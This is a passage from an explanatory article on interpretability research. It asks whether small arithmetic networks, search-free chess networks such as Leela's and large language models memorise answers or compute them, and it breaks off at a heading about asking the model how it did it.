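is 1 if all the strength is at one frequency, and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n frequencies. Doshi and colleagues averaged this measure over each neuron's connections and removed neurons one at a time. Starting with the least regular ones, the network gradually lost the wrong answers and stayed accurate on the held-out pairs. Starting with the most regular ones, it lost the held-out pairs and kept the wrong answers. Because the two removals did opposite damage, this is stronger evidence than a single ablation would have been.

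With enough weight decay, the memorising neurons almost disappeared. The network then scored 100% on the held-out pairs but only about 65% on its training data. The low training score was a sign of success here, because the network gave the right answer even where the training data contained a wrong one.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, went further and gave a network wrong answers for up to 80% of its training examples. They trained it on half of the table for addition modulo 113, so at 80% only about 1,280 examples were correct. The wrong answers heavily corrupted the network's output. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's connections, accuracy on the held-out pairs became nearly perfect, which showed that the network had learned the rule but its memorised answers had masked it.

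A poor test score therefore does not prove that a network lacks a general procedure. But the filter worked because people already knew what the procedure for this task looks like, and for most tasks nobody does. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the two mechanisms without that knowledge, by sorting whole neurons into a memorising group and a general group, but this improved accuracy much less. In their networks, the same neurons contributed to both mechanisms, whereas Doshi and colleagues had found largely separate neurons for each. The two teams used different activation functions, the formulas that determine how a neuron responds to its inputs, so neither result is likely to hold for every network.

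The balance also depends on the training setup. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network four times with 10% wrong answers and changed only the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Wrong training answers | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly 100% |
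| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalised well |
| 0.001 | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |

A network trained without weight decay had almost the same training score as one trained with a little, but it learned nothing that carried over to new pairs, while the other learned the rule. Wang and colleagues found no generalisation without weight decay, but Doshi and colleagues found that it could occur. The two groups used different activation functions and measures of error, so the data alone does not determine which mechanism develops.

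### Different routes to the same answers

Networks that have learned the rule can still differ in how they apply it. Varma and colleagues note that the set of frequencies varies between training runs and suggest that some sets are more efficient than others. The network of Doshi and colleagues also obtains the products of cosines in its own way. Each neuron adds two cosines and squares the result:

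(cos x + cos y)² = cos² x + 2 cos x cos y + cos² y

The middle term contains the product used in the trigonometric identity. The neurons have different starting angles, so the unwanted terms largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons' outputs.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same identities in a network that generates images. The task was addition modulo 23, with handwritten letters from A to W representing the numbers. Given pictures of C (2) and D (3), the network had to draw an F (5). It memorised the training pairs first and generalised much later. In the simplest version, with one picture per letter, it relied on four frequencies.

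If the training data included a sum such as 3 + 8, Kim and colleagues also never used its reverse, 8 + 3, as a test. Nanda and colleagues split the pairs at random, so a network that memorised its examples and ignored the order of the numbers could get about 30% of the held-out pairs right without learning to add. That could not explain a score near 100%, but it could make a mediocre score look like partial understanding of the rule.

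However, not every network uses the same method. Kim and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhong and others, who found that different network designs learn different solutions to modular addition, known as the "clock" and the "pizza". Someone who has identified the procedure in one network therefore needs to check before attributing it to another, even if both have perfect scores.

### How far the results apply to large models

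Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on tasks like modular addition, mainly by changing the size of the parameters at the start of training. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical methods, including linear regression. The late jump in test scores therefore results from particular training conditions. A model can learn a general procedure without one, so a smooth rise in test scores is not evidence that the model has only memorised.

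The results of experiments with wrong answers apply less well to image classification. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on photographs with varying shares of wrong labels. The network eventually fitted nearly all the labels, right and wrong, but its accuracy on clean test images fell as the share of wrong labels rose. This may be partly because recognising objects in photographs has no exact rule comparable to addition. Such networks may still retain some general ability. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that networks trained on corrupted labels tend to generalise poorly, but that their middle layers keep a surprising amount of information that would support correct answers.

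Large language models may not show the sharp jump seen in these small networks. Varma and colleagues attribute the jump to a gap between two groups of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient, the other slow to learn but efficient, with none in between. They expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in realistic settings too, but a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably vary widely in both. Its skills could then shift from memory to procedure at different times and to different degrees, without a visible jump in the overall score.

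Nanda and colleagues also trained their network on the same 3,800 or so examples about 10,000 times before it generalised, far more often than a large language model normally sees most of its training text. Critical data sizes and training times from these experiments therefore cannot be scaled up to such a model. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on this one task.

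The small experiments can refute general claims. A single well-understood network is enough to show that training can produce an exact procedure nobody programmed, and that a network that has memorised thousands of wrong answers may also have learned the rule they break. Only experiments on large language models can show how often either happens in those models, even for ordinary addition.

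## Does a chess network that does not search recall positions or work out moves?

Researchers could check every input for addition modulo 113 and describe the learned procedure with a formula. They can't do either for chess, which has far too many positions to list and no known formula for the best move. But chess has exact rules, millions of recorded games and engines that can grade any move.

A chess network can play without search by rating the moves in the current position and choosing the one it rates highest. If it plays well, it may have stored a great many answers, learned a way to work out moves, or both.

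### Learning from a search engine's scores

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a strong chess network that does not search. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds and recorded its estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion scored moves. The searches would have taken about 24 years if run one after another.

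Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score c into a chance of winning with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

so that an advantage of one pawn becomes 59%. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the right bin for a position and a move. To play, the network rates each legal move once, and the program picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

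This is a form of distillation, training a network to reproduce another system's outputs. Each Stockfish score summarises a search through many later positions. The network receives the score but not the lines of play behind it, so it must produce a similar number some other way, within a fixed number of layers.

The copy is good but imperfect. The table gives results from a tournament between the programs and from a set of 10,000 puzzles, which are positions with one clearly winning line. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of that line.

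| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was 171 rating points weaker in whole games. It was 412 points weaker than Stockfish, the engine that produced its training data, which means it would be expected to score about 9% against it.

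On Lichess, the same network reached a blitz (fast games) rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other bots. Stockfish, the engine it learned from, had a rating of 2713 against bots with 50 milliseconds per move. The network's 2895 does not show that it is stronger than Stockfish, because the 2895 and 2713 ratings come from different pools of players.

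Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Few people on Lichess play against bots regularly, so the two pools may be poorly matched, and bots may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. People also tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, so the network has to finish off won games, which it sometimes fails to do. The training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, so training did not favour a mate in three moves over a mate in five, and the network may switch between plans without completing any.

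To reduce this problem, they added a check to the program. If the network rated its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. Stockfish uses search, so search helped to finish some of the games.

### How many answers the network could store

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain these results, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. They took their test positions from games played in a later month, but 14.7% were also in the training data, mostly positions from the first few moves. Only 133 of the puzzle positions (1.33%) were in the training data. Recall of exact positions explains almost none of the puzzle score, because even if the network solved all 133 from memory, it still solved 95.3% of the rest.

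A second argument is that the network is probably too small to store most of its training labels. Each label is one of 128 bins, which takes 7 bits to specify, so the 15.3 billion labels contain at most 107 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, a network with 270 million parameters can hold about 0.97 billion bits, enough for less than 1% of the labels at 7 bits each.

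The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from random strings and models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and does not apply to every model and kind of data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small two-layer transformers and random labels and found 0.785 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits for factual knowledge if each fact appears 1,000 times in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, well above Song and Ye's result.

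| Bits per parameter | Capacity of the chess network | Largest share of labels it could store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.785 (Song and Ye) | 0.21 billion bits | 0.2% |
| 2 (*Physics of Language Models*) | 0.54 billion bits | 0.5% |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 0.97 billion bits | 0.9% |

The conclusion is the same in every row. The chess network also went through its training data only 2.67 times, which gave it far less opportunity to memorise each label than 1,000 repetitions would have. Even a perfect storage method would not have been enough, because the whole network contains 8.6 billion bits if each parameter is a 32-bit number, and the full table could need twelve times that.

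The figure of 107 billion is the weak point because it assumes that every label is unpredictable. In a lost position, nearly all moves fall into the lowest few bins, so a short rule could replace many separate entries. A player also needs only the best move in each position, not a score for every move. Storing the best move for each of the 530 million positions, with about 30 legal moves per position, would take roughly 2.6 billion bits. That is 2.7 times the highest capacity in the table, a much smaller margin than in the original comparison.

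A network can also rely on memorised detail when it is much too small to store all its training data. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit: they kept improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions. Those games contain roughly 15 million labels, or up to 107 million bits, about four times what a network of 7 million parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. The networks trained on all 10 million games did not overfit. This is more direct evidence against memorisation than the storage estimate, because a network that depended on memorised labels should have done better on the positions it had trained on than on new ones.

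The storage estimate also can rule out a memorised table but can't show that one exists, because a network with enough room for a table may still learn a procedure, as the addition network did. Some of Song and Ye's small networks had more than enough capacity to memorise their training data for modular division, yet they generalised straight away, without grokking. These networks learned the rule faster than they memorised an equally large set of random answers.

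### New positions that resemble old ones

The overlap figures include only exact copies, but a new position can still closely resemble earlier ones. Suppose a king stands on the back row behind three of its own pawns, and a rook can give checkmate along that row. The pattern is common, so it must occur many times in 10 million games. A puzzle that contains it counts as new even if it differs from a position in those games only in where one pawn stands on the other side of the board.

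A network could handle such a puzzle by interpolation, which means basing its answer to a new input on the answers to similar training examples. It could do this by storing the pattern those examples share, without storing each position. Interpolation often gives the right move, but it fails when a small difference matters. For example, if one of the three pawns has moved forward and the king can escape, the rook move may achieve nothing.

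An average score on ordinary puzzles cannot show whether the network is interpolating between positions it has seen or working out the consequences of moves. A better test would use pairs of positions that differ in one decisive detail and check whether the network changes its move when it should.

Another experiment by Ruoss and colleagues suggests that the network does more than store patterns. They compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 55% of the puzzles, while those with eight or sixteen layers solved about 80%. Storage capacity depends mainly on the number of parameters, so the improvement suggests that finding good moves requires several successive steps of computation. However, the four-layer network solved only 41%, and the 32-layer network did no better than the eight-layer one.

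The claim that memorisation is "ruled out" is therefore correct if memorisation means looking up exact positions in a table, but too strong if it includes adapting stored patterns to similar positions.

### Boards that no ordinary game produces

An out-of-distribution test makes it harder for a network to succeed by interpolation. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench. It learned to predict Stockfish's best move directly and could output illegal moves. The network of Ruoss and colleagues could not, because its program gave it only legal moves to evaluate.

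Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and become another piece. These included boards with three white queens, and boards where one player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They kept such positions for testing and added two further kinds:

- Chess960 starting positions, in which the pieces on the back row begin in a shuffled order. The pawns stand where they normally do, and both players have the same arrangement.
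- Extreme boards, on which White has a king, two to four rooks and between three and fifteen knights against a lone black king.

They measured how often the network's move was legal and how often it agreed with Stockfish 17.

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
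| Puzzles with the removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Extreme boards | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network still made legal moves on nine out of ten extreme boards, which were unlike anything in its training data. Most conceivable moves are illegal in any given position, so it must have learned how the pieces move in a way that carries over to unfamiliar boards. Its agreement with Stockfish fell much more than its rate of legal moves.

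Part of that fall comes from the measure. A puzzle has only one good move, but a starting position has several, and two strong players may well choose different ones. The top-ten measure, on the other hand, makes the network look better than it is. Mészáros and colleagues note that neither the network nor Stockfish moved a pawn by a single square from the shuffled starting positions, which leaves at most 12 moves to choose from. A random choice among 12 moves would land in a given top ten 83% of the time, so 88.8% is little evidence of skill. The same random choice would match Stockfish's first choice about 8% of the time, so 22.7% shows some skill, though far less than the network has in familiar positions.

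On an extreme board with 50 legal moves, a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice 2% of the time, and the network did no better. White has such a large advantage on these boards that many moves may win, so disagreement with Stockfish does not prove that a move was bad. Still, there is no sign that the network's skill at choosing moves carried over to these boards.

Whole games showed a similar difference between rules and strategy. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. But its ratings on Lichess were close, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on patterns and memorised openings, which are less useful in Chess960. The shuffled start may have weakened both sides in those games, whereas Stockfish searches in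 the same way from any position.

The researchers also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network had not trained on Horde and came last in that tournament, but it made legal moves 96% of the time. The standard version of Stockfish, by contrast, could not play because its goal is checkmate and White has no king. The researchers had to use a version whose programmers had added the variant's rules.

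The rules probably carry over better because they depend on less of the board. Whether a bishop can reach a square depends mostly on the squares in between, a relationship that appeared in hundreds of millions of training positions, but the quality of the move can depend on every piece. The network's rare illegal moves fit this explanation. In the puzzles with unfamiliar piece combinations, all four involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. To recognise a pin, the network has to relate the piece to both its king and an attacker further away. It still made only these four mistakes in 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

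*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a later version of the study for the 2026 ICML conference, calls the rule-following robust and the strategic reasoning more limited. "Robust" is fair for single moves but less so for whole games. In the Chess960 games, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 would be about 23%.

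### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network

These tests show where a network's skill fails, but not how it chooses a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the part that gives each legal move a probability. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It normally guides a search, but they studied it without one. Its training data came from an earlier Leela network that used search, so it was also trained by distillation.

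Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where information about a move might be. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to mate, it should contain information about the rook move while only the first position is on the board. (In these studies, a "move" is a move by one player, so the rook move is the third.)

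They found three kinds of evidence for this. The first came from activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the internal activity for a single square from that run into a run on the original position. If the network's output changed a lot, the activity for that square must have held information that mattered for the choice of move.

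They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

The second kind of evidence concerns how information moves between squares. An attention head is a component that copies information from some squares to others, and one head in layer 12 often copied it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set the single number controlling this connection to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head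 had a much smaller effect.

Finally, a probe trained to predict the third move from the network's internal activity predicted the correct landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters. The network probably uses this information, because interfering with it in the patching and ablation experiments changed the network's choice.

The patching experiment is also relevant to interpolation. Jenner and colleagues selected small changes to positions that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. In these positions at least, Leela's network reacted to a decisive detail when the rest of the board was the same.

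The results do not show how often the network looks ahead. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and the weaker one did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The evidence for looking ahead was weaker when the reply landed on a different square. In quiet positions, the network may rely entirely on heuristics.

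They did not examine the network of Ruoss and colleagues. They think it may look ahead internally, because the two networks are similar in design and strength.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. A line of seven moves contains four by the player and three by the opponent. The fifth move had a clear effect in many types of puzzle. The signal for the seventh move was weak, although a probe could still predict that move better from the trained network than from a random one.

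The head in layer 12 responded most strongly when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. It responded to the same pattern at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. This suggests that training produced a mechanism the network can use at several depths, which it would not need if it had memorised each combination separately.

Jenner and colleagues had traced only one line of play per position. A search compares several lines, so Cruz looked at 609 puzzles in which the network was nearly evenly divided between two good first moves. Interfering with the later square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The consequences of both lines therefore seemed to affect the decision, as they would in a search.

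This is still more limited than the search in a chess engine, which can examine millions of lines and go deeper if it has more time. A 15-layer network does a fixed amount of computation for each position. Cruz also accepts that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A mechanism that recognises "sacrifice, capture, checkmate" on any part of the board is more general than a stored position, but it may miss a combination that follows a different pattern.

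### When the right move disappears in the last layers

Even if a network can look ahead, it does not always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose after each layer if the remaining layers added nothing. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the complete network chose another move. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

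They collected 8,648 such puzzles using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to find the rest of the winning line once the correct earlier moves had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. The network usually played a quiet move instead, one that neither captured a piece nor gave check.

In these positions, look-ahead supported the right move even though the network did not play it, which suggests that a middle layer had not found the move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found similar signs of look-ahead. Activity on the landing square of the third move still affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one puzzle, cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the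 probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

They then looked for what had overridden it. Compared with earlier layers, the late layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference was responsible, they steered the network, which means they added a fixed pattern to its internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. When they steered it in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

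On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the network. But the puzzles favour bold moves, so steering towards boldness could raise the score without restoring a solution that the network had already found. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The 71.7% is therefore good evidence that caution contributed to the errors, but it does not measure exactly how many solutions caution had suppressed.

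Training on the forgotten puzzles would not have taught the network the cautious moves either. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. The positions had probably never come up in training. The likely explanation is that caution was a useful heuristic in most training games, and the network also applied it in positions where it was wrong.

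### How a working procedure can be outvoted

A network's choice of move depends on the combined effect of many components, and look-ahead is only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that look-ahead adds 3 points to the score of a sacrifice, while a preference for safety subtracts 2 from the sacrifice and adds 2 to a quiet move. The sacrifice ends with 1 point and the quiet move with 2. If these are the only two moves, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the sacrifice 27% and the quiet move 73%, so the network plays the quiet move.

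If a researcher now removes the look-ahead, the sacrifice's score falls to −2 and its probability to about 2%. This shows that look-ahead affects the output, but the network plays the wrong move with or without it. Predicting the network's move would also require knowing the strength of every component that counteracts the look-ahead, and how that strength varies between positions.

The same thing happened in the addition networks trained on wrong answers, where memorised errors masked a rule the network had learned. In Leela, a general heuristic seems to mask the solution, rather than stored answers. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that the network cannot calculate the right one, and even with evidence that it looks ahead in some positions, it may still play a wrong move in others.

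Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but they ran their steering and look-ahead experiments on a single network. They do not explain exactly how the network represents its preference for safety. They measured this preference with Stockfish 8's hand-written features, which may not match the features the network uses.

Caution in the last layers can help as well as hurt. A further test used the full Leela engine, with search, to compare the normal network with a version that took its move probabilities from the layer before the last. The last layer made the engine search longer to find the solution to the forgotten puzzles, but it made the search more efficient on puzzles that the network already solved.

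## Do language models calculate sums or recall them?

A large language model could easily store a table of small sums, although no table could cover all of chess. A model that correctly answers 36 + 59 may therefore have memorised the answer, as many people have memorised that 7 × 8 is 56, or it may calculate it.

### How many sums fit into a model

There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000. Their answers run from 0 to 1,998, so storing each one takes about 11 bits, and the full table takes about 11 million bits. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter applies, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. The table would fill about 0.04% of that space.

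There are a trillion sums of two numbers below 1,000,000, and each answer takes about 21 bits. A table of them all would need 21 trillion bits, which is more than 700 times the model's capacity, or over 350 times if the table listed each pair only once, regardless of order. Even if the model stored nothing but sums, it could not hold all the sums for numbers up to 60,000.

A full table of six-digit sums would be too large for a model to store, so a model that reliably adds random six-digit numbers must use something more compact. A table of sums below 1,000 could fit, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether it calculates those sums or recalls them.

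### Many partial rules at once

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =". Every number was a single token, which Llama3-8B allows for numbers up to 1,000. The model therefore receives 226 as one symbol and has to learn from its training text how that symbol relates to 225 or 68.

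Nikankin and colleagues located the circuit for arithmetic with activation patching, the same method that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the middle and late layers then raise the scores of possible answers. When they replaced all activity outside the circuit with its average over many sums, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

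In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough for high performance. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. This requires only a rough comparison of the two numbers, not the exact result. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to heuristics of this kind.

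Several heuristics together can give the answer, even though no single one does. The table shows how this might work for 226 − 68 = 158. The first heuristic is the one just described, and the others are invented. Each heuristic adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 158 | 159 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
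| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer wins by a single point, so 158, 168 and 178 would tie if the last rule did not respond to this subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the model depends on these neurons. They first switched off one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums the heuristic should apply to, and by less on other sums. Then, for individual sums, they removed the neurons that best fitted the heuristics that should apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

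Each heuristic covers many more problems than an entry in a table does. About 25,900 subtractions of numbers below 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, and a single neuron contributes to the answers to many of them. The heuristics also differ from the method children learn at school, which repeats the same few steps for each column of digits and works for numbers of any length. A rule about results between 150 and 180 does not help when the result is 150,000.

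The models' errors also fit this account. When a model got a sum wrong, the heuristics had raised the right answer's score by less in total than when it got one right, either because some did not respond when they should have or because their effect on the score was too small. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the models to fail on sums to which too few heuristics applied, but the sums with wrong answers had slightly more on average.

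In the grokking experiments, small networks first memorised answers and later switched to a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and found none. The heuristics developed gradually, and the model depended on them in every copy examined. However, the earliest copy came from step 23,000 of 143,000 in training, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so the researchers could have missed an earlier phase of memorisation.

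### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a single procedure. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Inside these models, the representation of a number a is close to a combination of nine values: a itself, and

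cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each period T gives a circle that the number a goes around once every time it increases by T. Combining a circle with the straight line for a itself gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The small networks for modular addition also used angles, but the periods here suit decimal numbers. For example, a number's position on the T = 10 circle gives its last digit.

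To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The straight line separates 95 from 195. The line alone would be enough for addition if the values inside a network were exact, but they are imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations, with a very close fit, and used it to add. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the circles protect against such errors. Neighbouring numbers on the circle of ten are 36 degrees apart, so a small disturbance does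 not turn one digit into the next.

To check that the model uses the helix, they used activation patching, inserting activity for the correct first number into a run where the first number was different. Inserting the model's own activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activity did about as much damage as removing the number's whole representation in that layer.

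Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced where GPT-J does the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They could not isolate the exact operation that combines the two helices into one, but they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities found in the small networks.

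GPT-J's mistakes are separate evidence against the school method. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A forgotten carry would explain an answer 10 too low, but only if the last digits add up to at least 10, and such sums were not significantly more common among these errors. The mistakes more likely arise when the late layers convert the helix into an answer, because the layers' scores repeat with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one also score highly.

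### A rough size and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92".
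2. The other works out the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the answer ends in 5.
3. Later components combine the two results. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

The estimate can be wrong by a few units without affecting the answer, because the last digit corrects it. The last digit comes from a small lookup table: the model has memorised which digit results from each of the 100 possible pairs of final digits. It uses this table for sums it may never have seen, so recall is one step in a more general calculation.

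The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain why the same component affects a journal's date.

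*Circuit Tracing* describes the method behind these results. Researchers replace parts of the model with approximations that are easier to interpret, then trace how these components influence one another on a particular prompt. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The two paths therefore only partly explain how Claude adds, and other mechanisms may contribute.

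### How far the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use one for addition. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The two accounts differ partly because Kantamneni and Tegmark start from how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues start from what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that reads the circle of ten might be active whenever the result ends in 8. The first team would call it part of the rotation procedure, and the second a heuristic. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, they kept about 75% of the performance.

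The teams still disagree about whether the parts form one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating patterns matter but think the models use other features too. They acknowledge that their categories depend on patterns people could recognise by eye, so they could have missed a more unified procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods. The helix for the sum explains less of the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think this model probably uses a modified procedure.

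Claude's two paths resemble parts of both descriptions, since the last-digit path does the same job as a circle of ten and the size estimate is similar to a rule about a range of results. In all three accounts, the model works out several incomplete facts about the answer in parallel and chooses the number that fits them best. None of them describes the model retrieving 95 as the stored answer to 36 + 59, or adding column by column and carrying.

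This evidence comes from short numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, and the other two studies of addition concentrated on numbers below 100. Length may matter a lot, because GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and Llama3-8B has to combine several tokens for numbers above 1,000. Gemma-2-9B receives every digit as a separate token, so it needs an additional way to combine them. The studies therefore explain how models do sums that they have room to store, but not six-digit sums, which are too numerous to store in a complete table.

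The models themselves were released between 2021 and 2024, and later ones may add differently.

### Asking the model how it did it

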